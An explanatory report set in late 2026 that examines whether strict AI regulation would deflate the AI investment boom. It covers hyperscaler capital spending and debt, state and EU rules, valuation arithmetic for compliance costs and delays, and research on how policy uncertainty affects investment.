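# Would Strict AI Regulation Deflate the AI Investment Boom, and When Should Governments Act?

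## The boom, the proposed rules, and what deflation would mean

The AI investment boom is the surge of spending on data centers, computer chips and power equipment that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a chatbot, in late 2022. Four years later, this spending totals hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and American share prices, lending and economic growth have come to depend on it. AI systems have also become capable enough that many legislators, and some of the people who run AI companies, want the law to govern how developers build and release them. Investors, politicians and safety researchers disagree about whether strict rules would deflate the boom and, if they might, whether governments should act now, wait or leave the industry alone. They often disagree because they mean different things by "regulation" and "the boom".

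Strict regulation means rules that can delay, limit or forbid the training, release or physical expansion of AI. (Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model.) A law that only requires a company to publish documents does not count as strict.

### Who spends the money, and on what

Capital spending is what a company spends on assets that last for years. In this boom, those are mainly data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, along with the chips inside and the equipment that powers them. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that rent out computing. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology blogger Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have told investors to expect for 2026 and gets $720 to $740 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.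 That was also 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, and the expected 2026 total is nearly triple the 2024 total.

Estimates of the whole boom differ because people count different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a Goldman Sachs figure of about $600 billion for AI investment in the United States for the year. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports estimates as high as $800 billion for AI infrastructure. The hyperscalers' own totals leave out Oracle and the smaller builders, and they include assets that have little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. A fair estimate for 2026 is between $600 billion and $800 billion. Early guidance for 2027 is higher, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry adopts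 serious "pacing", the current term for a deliberate slowdown.

The table shows Fitzgerald's spending figures alongside this year's bond sales, which Brill (2026) lists in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* Brill runs corporate bond portfolios at the fund manager Invesco.

| Company | Expected capital spending, 2026 | Bonds sold in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $63 billion, plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies |
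| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $45 billion, plus about $35 billion in foreign currencies |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | none |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $25 billion |
| Oracle | outside Fitzgerald's tally | $25 billion |

Much of this money goes straight to makers of computer hardware. At Google, about 65 percent of third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure bought servers and networking equipment. These generally last six years, so a company that buys a server in 2026 has until about 2032 to earn back the price. The other 35 percent went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Investors watch Nvidia more closely than any other chip seller; its large American rivals are Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, either directly or inside computers assembled in Mexico. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts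 US imports from Taiwan at a little over $20 billion in a month, roughly the same as imports from China.

### Who lends

Until about 2025 the hyperscalers paid for most of this out of their own cash. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Hendrix (2025), in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, that Oracle's huge contract with OpenAI was a turning point. In her account, Oracle did not have the cash to carry out the contract and would have to fund it with debt. Since then even the richest builders have run short of spare cash. Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) at the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally fell to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

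They have made up the difference by borrowing. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion this year, more than double last year's and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A wider Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks all fund this lending, directly or indirectly.

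Other borrowing stays off the hyperscalers' books. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a common arrangement. A group of investors sets up a separate company to own a data center and provides part of the money as shareholders, and the company borrows the rest from private lenders. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing power, and may guarantee some of the obligations. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas look much like this. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will put up 20 percent of an expected $41 billion and rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so others will have to provide the remaining $33 billion or so. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' ordinary debts and such promises together exceed $4 trillion. Google alone had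 $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

Neoclouds are smaller and more fragile than the hyperscalers. These younger companies, such as CoreWeave, borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent out their use. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing on an enormous scale and often take money from the companies that supply it. West gave Hendrix the example of Nvidia, which was to pay OpenAI for each gigawatt of capacity that OpenAI brought online, while OpenAI bought Nvidia's chips. One firm can be another's supplier, customer and investor at once, so trouble at either affects the other in several ways. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

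Brill is less worried. Hyperscaler debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization have grown by $323 billion. Brill expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. The comparison of debt with earnings makes the borrowers look somewhat stronger than they are, because these earnings exclude depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment such as six-year servers wearing out. Brill's employer may also own some of the hyperscalers' bonds.

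### Four kinds of rule

The rules under debate fall into four kinds: those that target the AI industry's paperwork, the timing of new models, the industry's buildings, and training itself. Their legal standing differs a good deal.

Disclosure and audit rules are law in three large states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers, a payments-industry news site. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect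 on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of these duties stops a company from training or releasing a model, so the laws fall short of strict regulation. A $1 million fine is also small for a large developer, since OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes.

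Rules that would make a company test and wait are still proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a prominent plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. A company with a new model much stronger than its last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would delay further development rather than the sale of a finished product, and the two kinds of delay would cost a company different amounts. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

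Some limits on building data centers are already law. Residents object to the centers' size, water use and effect on electricity bills, and some fear for their jobs. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted of a $20 billion Amazon project, but the next year, before the November 2026 elections, he signed an executive order with strict new requirements for developers. According to Axios, the order's subjects include energy costs, environmental protection and transparency. It also gives municipalities more say over what gets built. Shapiro's Republican opponent was campaigning to halt data-center development, which is usually done through a moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction. Several candidates opposed to new data centers won in November, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

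Local opposition can hold back data center construction without any state law. It blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures from the tracking group Data Center Watch cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The figures combine delays with cancellations, so the construction permanently lost must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

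A halt or cap on frontier training would go furthest, but it has the least legal standing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 *Time* essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, to be lowered over the years. Both remain proposals. Pennsylvania's order, which regulates buildings, is the only one of all these examples that is both strict and in force.

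### What would count as deflation

Deflation of the boom means a large and lasting fall in AI share prices, in AI capital spending, or in the funding available to AI companies. For share prices, the usual thresholds are a 10 percent fall from the last peak, which traders call a correction, and a 20 percent fall, which they call a bear market. Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, had passed the 10 percent mark. Capital spending would have to fall well below the previous year's level. Spending less than planned would not be enough. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The signs of a collapse in funding would be failed share sales and lenders refusing new loans or charging far more for them.

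These measures diverged in the autumn of 2026. By early December share prices had fallen a long way, but capital spending was still rising and funding was still available, on somewhat stiffer terms. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 percent of its market value, about $500 billion, on October 29, the worst trading day in its history (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Its managers had just confirmed their spending plan for 2026 and promised a significant increase for 2027. A wider sell-off followed, and at one point on November 25 the Nasdaq 100 was 20 percent below its October record. A week before that low, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. The price fell below $83 within days, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised. Bond investors also kept buying. At the end of November, according to Brill, companies with good credit were paying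 just under 0.8 percentage points more interest than the US government, although investors had begun to charge Oracle more.

A one-day fall proves much less than any of this, partly because prices reverse. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) recorded a 1.3 percent gain in the Nasdaq composite, a broader index, on Tuesday, December 1. By Friday the same index was dropping 2.4 percent in a day, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported. Investors may also be reacting to several pieces of news at once. That Friday they were responding to a stall in OpenAI's revenue, a report that Nvidia would miss a filing deadline, and an unexpected drop in American employment. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) listed no new AI law among the causes, and more companies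 in the S&P 500 rose that day than fell, even as the index lost 1.5 percent. The starting point matters too. By 凤凰网's figures, the Nasdaq 100's 20 percent fall left the index 0.6 percent below where it had begun the year.

Even a lasting fall would not show whether the boom had been a bubble, meaning a period in which prices or investment exceed what later revenue can justify. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Hendrix in November 2025 that a bubble was more likely than not. Cummings compared the spending of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, about $400 billion a year, with the $15 to $20 billion that their AI products brought in. The companies were then paying out of earnings, but Cummings did not find this reassuring. If they spend $400 billion and get back $50 billion, shareholders are $350 billion poorer however the companies raised the money. Cummings granted that nobody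 could be certain beforehand, since investors would react at once if everyone agreed that prices were too high.

The same four companies now spend far more, but revenue has grown too. OpenAI was heading for $20 billion of yearly revenue when Cummings spoke, and it reached an annual rate of about $50 billion in November 2026, though that was nearly 20 percent below its own target for the quarter and no higher than two months before. Google's cloud revenue has more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." It is too early to know whether revenue will catch up with spending, and regulation could make the question harder to answer even in hindsight. If a government stopped construction in 2027 and revenue then disappointed, it would be hard to tell whether the investment had been foolish or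 the law had kept it from paying off.

### Four answers

The AI executives and Republican politicians who spoke privately to Axios are the most afraid that regulation would cause a crash. They worry that limits on data centers will deprive AI companies of the computing power they need to improve their models, and that investors will then doubt that the spending, borrowing and share prices are justified.

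Others expect the boom to fail whatever governments do, and expect regulation to take the blame. Gary Gensler, an economist at MIT and a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, at least expects the boom to fail. "It's already a bubble," he said in November, in remarks that Landymore quotes. The expectation about blame is a guess about how voters and investors would react if a crash followed a new law.

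A third camp thinks limits would make the boom sounder. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes proposals by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School, who wants Congress to restrict circular investment and debt that hides risk, and to separate the companies that develop AI software from those that own data centers. These rules mostly concern finance and ownership, so they would add to the four kinds above.

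Some people would accept a crash for the sake of safety. In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down every large computing cluster that trains AI and to enforce the ban even at some risk of nuclear war, a far more serious danger than a stock market crash.

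## How a rule changes what an AI company is worth

People who fear a regulatory crash assume that strict rules would make AI companies worth much less. The size of the drop depends on whether a rule raises a company's costs, delays its profits, slows its growth or frightens its investors, and simple arithmetic shows that these effects differ widely.

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so investors value a company by estimating the cash it will generate each year and adding up those amounts. They count later cash for less, because they could have invested the same money elsewhere and because the forecast may be wrong. The yearly return they demand to make up for this is called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a payment of 110 a year from now is worth 100 today.

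If cash flow grows at the same rate forever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

V = C / (r − g)

V is the company's value today, C is next year's free cash flow, r is the discount rate, and g is the yearly growth rate of the cash flow. The formula only works if g is lower than r.

Suppose a company expects a cash flow of 10 next year (in billions of dollars, say), growing at 6 percent a year forever, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Next year's 10 is worth 9.09 today, the following year's 10.6 is worth 8.76, and each later payment is worth about 3.6 percent less than the one before it. All the payments together are worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.06), or 250, today. Only 31 percent of that comes from the first ten years. Without growth, the company would be worth 100, so investors are paying the other 150 for growth that has not happened yet.

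The value of real AI companies depends even more on growth. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At the example's rates, Anthropic would need $52 billion of free cash flow next year to be worth that much, which is more than OpenAI's annual revenue. Anthropic's shareholders must therefore expect growth much faster than 6 percent for some years.

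### One company, several rules

Suppose the company in the example keeps a quarter of its revenue as cash, so its cash flow of 10 comes from revenue of 40. A rule that costs 2 percent of revenue reduces its annual cash flow by 0.8, to 9.2. The table compares that cost with other changes a rule might cause.

| Change | Calculation | Value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 / (0.10 − 0.06) | 250 | none |
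| Compliance cost of 2% of revenue | 9.2 / (0.10 − 0.06) | 230 | 8% |
| Every cash flow arrives three months late | 250 / 1.10^0.25 | 244 | 2.4% |
| Every cash flow arrives a year late | 250 / 1.10 | 227 | 9% |
| Growth is one point lower | 10 / (0.10 − 0.05) | 200 | 20% |
| Discount rate is one point higher | 10 / (0.11 − 0.06) | 200 | 20% |
| Growth stops for good | 10 / 0.10 | 100 | 60% |

By the usual thresholds for share prices, the loss in value from the compliance cost would be too small to count as a correction, while the loss from one point less growth would count as a bear market. The difference between the two losses is larger for faster-growing companies. A compliance cost of 2 percent of revenue takes 8 percent of the company's value at any growth rate. At 8 percent growth, the company would be worth 500 and would lose a third of that if growth fell by one point. At 2 percent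 growth, it would be worth 125 and would lose only 11 percent.

Share prices sometimes react this strongly to modest news about growth. In December 2024, Adobe's shares lost nearly 12 percent in a day after the company forecast revenue slightly below what analysts expected (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025, *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations*). In the example, cutting growth by a little over half a percentage point would lower the company's value by about the same percentage.

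Both 20 percent falls in the table assume that investors expect the change in growth or the discount rate to be permanent. If either were one percentage point worse for three years and then returned to normal, the company would lose less than 3 percent of its value.

Delays also have to be long or repeated to do much harm. The longest wait in Amodei's plan is about three months, and postponing every payment once by that much lowers the company's value by only 2.4 percent. But the wait would recur with each big advance. If all the company's growth comes from new models and one arrives every year, adding three months to each cycle spreads 6 percent growth over 15 months. Yearly growth then falls to about 4.8 percent, and the company loses nearly a quarter of its value. With a new model every two years, the loss is about 15 percent. These estimates are high, because engineers could keep preparing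 the next model with older tools during the wait.

### What the example leaves out

The delays in the table postpone every payment, including those from products already on sale. But a rule that delays only new models doesn't interrupt existing revenue. If cash flow stayed at 10 for a second year and then resumed its growth, the company would lose about 5.5 percent of its value instead of 9.

The estimate of a 60 percent fall under a permanent halt is also too high, because a company that could not train bigger models would stop spending money on them. If the savings raised its cash flow from 10 to 15, it would be worth 150 rather than 100. But those savings would be lost revenue for its suppliers, Nvidia and the builders.

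A bigger difficulty is that some AI companies, lately including Amazon, Google and Meta, have no positive cash flow to put into the formula. An analyst must then forecast each year separately until cash flow turns positive, which makes the valuation depend even more on growth and the discount rate. The effect of a rule also depends on profit margins. If a start-up keeps 5 percent of its revenue as cash flow, a compliance cost of 2 percent of revenue takes 40 percent of that cash flow.

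Using one growth rate and one discount rate also hides the separate risks within an AI company. In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard method gives no value to managers' freedom to postpone, expand or abandon a project. They would value each stage of a company's plans separately, with its own probability of success, and count regulatory clearance as a stage. Under this method, a rule can change a project's chance of success as well as its timing. Suppose half of the example's 150 of growth value depends on a model that has an 80 percent chance of passing a required government test. The expected loss is 15, or 6 percent of the company's value, before counting any delay. The method is still a way of organizing guesses, since Kurz and colleagues have tried it on only one firm, an energy-software company.

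### What compliance actually costs

The example's 2 percent of revenue is far above what anyone has estimated for a frontier developer. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, made one of the more detailed estimates in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), while European governments were still negotiating the EU's AI Act. It estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft under discussion, the European Parliament's Article 28b. For each model, it assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months of internal testing. It then added the costs of outside testing, technical documents and a quality management system, drawing on expert interviews and on costs in industries such as cars and medical devices.

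The total came to about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, a size no developer had yet reached. That was 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion needed to build such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth as much computation, the cost was about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment. The Future Society, which was campaigning for stricter rules, called its sums back-of-the-envelope. It counted only work beyond what developers already did and left out the cost of any delay. Even if the true cost for the larger model were ten times higher, it would be only 0.7 percent of the investment. Training costs have also risen since the estimate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020 and passes $1 billion by 2027.

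Most American estimates come from people who think the burden is too heavy. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups replied that this was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

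Rinehart used a similar method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) to estimate that compliance with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Chatbot estimates like these are weak evidence, and New York has since changed the law. The amendment lowered the penalties and defines a "large" developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Official estimates are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found that one federal estimate of a paperwork burden was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

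The table compares these figures with revenue of $500 million, the level above which California and New York treat a developer as large. The cost of the New York hours is based on $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that economists used in an official California estimate.

| Rule | Estimate for one company | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule (Rinehart) | $570,000–$815,500 a year | 0.11–0.16% |
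| RAISE Act before amendment (Rinehart) | $108,000–$283,000 in the first year | 0.02–0.06% |
| Draft EU article (The Future Society) | €1.4 million for one very large model | about 0.3% |

A cost of 0.3 percent of revenue would lower the example company's value by a little over 1 percent. OpenAI's revenue is about a hundred times the threshold, so the same amount would be too small to notice in its share price. Paperwork costs cannot deflate a boom in which investors have priced companies on growth, but a lasting loss of growth or lasting fear among investors can.

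*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites larger estimates for the EU, of up to €400,000 per system, or as much as 17 percent on top of development costs. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Much of the compliance work costs about the same for a large model as for a small one, which is why The Future Society's percentage falls so steeply as models grow. A billion-dollar training run is therefore unlikely to incur the full 17 percent, which would come to $170 million.

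Fines reduce a company's value by less than their headline rates suggest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. For the example company, the maximum fine would be a single payment of 1.2, less than half a percent of its value. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* suggests that developers may have to comply by holding back their most advanced models until evaluators judge them safe. Delaying every model in this way could cost far more than the fine.

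Broad rules can also affect AI developers through their customers. In September 2025 California was considering a bill on automated decisions that would have covered almost any business software. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, again used language models to estimate the cost, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. If such costs discouraged these software users from buying AI, developers would grow more slowly without paying for any compliance themselves.

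### How rules can raise a company's value

Rules can protect established companies from new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan on these grounds, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported the remark after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on the same day for strict limits. The worry extends beyond Republicans. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants the government to regulate AI but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

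The charge has some merit because fixed costs weigh most on small firms. In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs as a share of investment are almost 20 times higher for the smaller model than for the largest. A specialist quoted by TechRepublic says start-ups have struggled most with the EU's documentation requirements because they lack their own lawyers. A large company may even benefit. Suppose a rule costs the example company 2 percent of revenue but keeps out a rival. If the company can then raise its prices by 2 percent without losing customers, its value returns to about 250. Shareholders would be no worse off, but customers would pay more, and the rival might never build its data centers. Share prices could therefore hold steady while capital spending fell.

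Current laws do not work this way. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither the California nor the New York law is meant to apply to small developers, and the $500 million threshold spares most challengers the heavier duties. Amodei's waiting period might favor challengers, since it would bind a company that had just made a large advance and give the others time to catch up. Sacks's charge better fits outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, because a newcomer would have to pay for them before it earned much revenue from frontier models.

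Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes, than on government approval. Liability would cause no delay, but it would lower expected cash flow by the likely damages, and it might raise the discount rate if investors feared a ruinous lawsuit.

Another possible benefit is trust. A hospital or bank cannot easily check a developer's safety claims, so it may buy less AI than it would if someone independent had checked them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors examine developers' safety and security with access to confidential information, including how developers use models internally before release. The Decoder reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects insurers to play a part, as they could refuse to cover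 companies that rely heavily on AI unless someone has evaluated it independently.

In the example, a rule costing 2 percent of revenue would pay for itself if it added about a third of a percentage point to long-run growth. Nobody has shown that audits do this. Distrust also does not seem to be limiting sales now, since Microsoft and others have more demand than they can supply. Trust could matter more once supply catches up with demand, or after a serious accident.

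The best financial argument for strict rules is that they can make such an accident less likely. A 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that wipes out a company lowers its value about as much as adding a point to the discount rate. Suppose one point of the example's 10 percent discount rate compensates investors for that risk. A rule that halved the risk would lower the rate to 9.5 percent and raise the company's value to 286, a 14 percent gain that would more than cover the 2 percent compliance cost.

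Companies might not take the same precautions voluntarily. An accident at one developer could lead to public anger and emergency laws that hurt all of them, so a careful developer pays for its own safety and still suffers from its rivals' mistakes. A common rule could make all of them more valuable, even if none would take the precautions alone. The size of the gain is unknown because nobody can measure the yearly risk of such an accident. Share prices also leave out the worst case, human extinction, almost entirely, because an investor who correctly predicts it has no way to profit.

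### Why prices might fall without any new rule

Share prices can rise and then collapse during a technological revolution without regulation, and without investors making any mistake. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. So if AI shares fell after a strict law passed, the law would be an obvious possible cause, but not the only one.

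The model economy has a large old sector and a tiny new one that tries out an invention. Nobody knows how much the invention would raise productivity if everyone used it. Investors learn by watching the new sector, and after some years they decide whether to convert the whole economy. Most inventions stay small, as airships did. In the simulations, the chance of widespread adoption starts at about 2 percent.

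Early on, uncertainty about growth makes the new sector's shares more valuable. In the worked example, a company certain to grow at 6 percent is worth 250. If growth is equally likely to be 5 or 7 percent, the company is worth 200 in one case and 333 in the other, for an average of 267. Investors also demand little extra return for the risk, because a failure in a tiny sector would hardly affect the rest of their wealth.

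Good news about productivity then raises expected profits, which pushes the shares up. It also makes widespread adoption more likely, which would leave everyone's income dependent on the same uncertain technology. Investors can no longer escape that risk by spreading their money around, so they demand a higher return, which pushes the shares down. The effect of higher expected profits is larger at first, but the rise in the return investors demand eventually outweighs it, and the shares fall even though the technology is succeeding.

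Conversion goes ahead when the expected gain in productivity, written m, is large enough:

m ≥ −log(1 − k) / A + ½ (a − 1) A s²

Here k is the share of capital that conversion uses up, a measures investors' dislike of risk, s² measures the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A rises with the time left to use the technology. Pástor and Veronesi did not include a regulator, but the formula suggests how one could affect adoption. Strict licensing would raise k and make adoption harder to justify, while safety testing that answered some of the open questions about the gain would lower s² and make adoption easier to justify.

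In 50,000 simulations, prices took an average of five years to fall from peak to trough during a technological revolution, but less than 2.6 years in a tenth of cases. Investors in the model don't foresee the fall. They expect a fair return at every moment, and the bubble is visible only afterwards, because historians look back at the few inventions that transformed the economy.

The internet boom fits the model reasonably well. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, as the model predicts for a technology whose risk is spreading. American railroad shares behaved similarly in the 1850s. But two episodes are limited evidence, and overly optimistic investors would also produce a boom, a fall and large price swings. The model also assumes that the new sector is tiny, which fits AI in 2026 poorly. If the model applies at all, the AI boom is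 probably well past its early phase.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI's risk already affects the whole market. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and sorted companies by how closely their shares had moved with growth in that use. The most exposed fifth then earned 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed fifth. Borri and colleagues consider this consistent with Pástor and Veronesi's account, in which investors earn extra for holding a risk they cannot avoid. But the gap compounds to more than 35 percent a year, which is very large for such a reward. Investors were probably also revising their views of which companies AI would help, which Borri and colleagues accept as a possible explanation. Their data cover about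 2 percent of the world's AI use, from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pástor and Veronesi later applied similar reasoning to governments in *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (2012). In their model, investors have learned from experience how the current policy affects profits, but they can only guess at the effects of a new one. Share prices therefore fall, on average, when a government announces a change, even if it chose the change for good economic reasons. The fall is larger when the new policy's effects are harder to predict. Prices can still rise if the old policy was bad enough.

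Uncertainty about a rule can therefore hurt a company, apart from the cost of complying with it. TechRepublic's specialist said companies were delaying European launches because "the compliance path isn't clear", although they did not object to the law's aims. In the example, lasting uncertainty that added half a percentage point to the discount rate would cut the company's value by 11 percent, more than the compliance cost of 2 percent of revenue would.

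In *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia* (2013), Pástor and Veronesi added that investors demand higher returns for bearing political uncertainty when the economy is weak. Governments are more likely to change policy in bad times, which partly protects shareholders, but nobody knows what the new policy will be. By this reasoning, an unresolved fight over AI law would hurt share prices more in a recession than during steady growth.

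## How rules change building plans and the supply of capital

Investors can revalue a company within minutes of hearing about a new law, but builders react more slowly and for different reasons. A company can't recover what it spent on foundations and a grid connection if a later law makes the site useless, so it may do better to wait until it knows what the law will be. If enough companies wait, spending falls before any rule takes effect.

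### The value of waiting

Suppose a data center costs 100 to build, and the state legislature will decide in a year whether to restrict such centers. The center would be worth 150 without restrictions and 70 with them. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the discount rate is 10 percent, as in the earlier valuation example.

| Choice | No restrictions | Restrictions | Expected gain, valued today |
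|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 150 − 100 = 50 | 70 − 100 = −30 | (50 − 30) / 2 = 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 50, a year late | do not build: 0 | (50 / 2) / 1.10 = 22.7 |

Building now has an expected gain of 10, but waiting a year is worth more than twice as much. Waiting costs the company only 4.5 if the legislature does nothing, because a profit of 50 arrives a year late, but it avoids a loss of 30 if the restrictions pass.

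Even a modest threat of restrictions is enough to delay building. In this example, the company does better to wait once the chance of restrictions exceeds about 13 percent, although building at once would still make money on average until that chance reached 62 percent. The delay can also last as long as the threat does. Even if the legislature took nine years to decide, the company would still do better to wait.

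This result depends on the company being unable to recover its spending. If it could sell the restricted center for 96, it would build immediately. Money spent on servers is easier to recover than money spent on buildings, since a company can truck servers to another state. A moratorium in one state therefore puts less money at risk than a worldwide cap on training, which would make servers less valuable everywhere.

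Waiting also makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there afterward. If a rival would take more than 56 percent of the profit in the meantime, the company should build now. AI companies worry a great deal about losing business to rivals while they wait. Amodei said in December 2025 that a shortage of computing capacity could send Anthropic's customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

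If the legislature instead passes a strict rule today that leaves the center worth 105, the company is worse off than it was under the threat, when the center's expected value was 110. But it builds, because it no longer has a reason to wait. A known strict rule can therefore reduce investment less than a long threat of one, as long as projects are still profitable under the rule. If the rule left the center worth only 70, the company would abandon the project permanently.

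### What studies of uncertainty have found

Testing whether companies behave this way requires a measure of uncertainty about policy. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built one from how often newspaper articles mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. They then used data on more than 21,000 listed American firms from 1985 to 2012 to compare companies that depend heavily on federal purchases with companies that don't.

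The index rose 135 percent between 2006 and 2012. The results imply that a rise this large lowers quarterly investment by about a sixth of its typical rate at a company that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government. Sales did not clearly fall at the same time, which suggests that these companies were postponing projects rather than reacting to lost customers.

AI companies mostly worry about regulation, not government purchases, so finance may be a closer comparison because it is heavily regulated and sells little to the government. Baker and colleagues found a statistically clear but small effect in finance. When uncertainty about financial regulation doubled, the quarterly investment rate fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The median rate for all firms was 4.2 percent.

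In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) found a larger average effect using a version of the same index. A doubling of policy uncertainty was associated with an 8.7 percent fall in quarterly investment rates, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The fall deepened for four or five quarters and could last for eight. Companies then caught up on postponed projects, but the recovery took two to three years. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger where companies could not easily reverse their spending.

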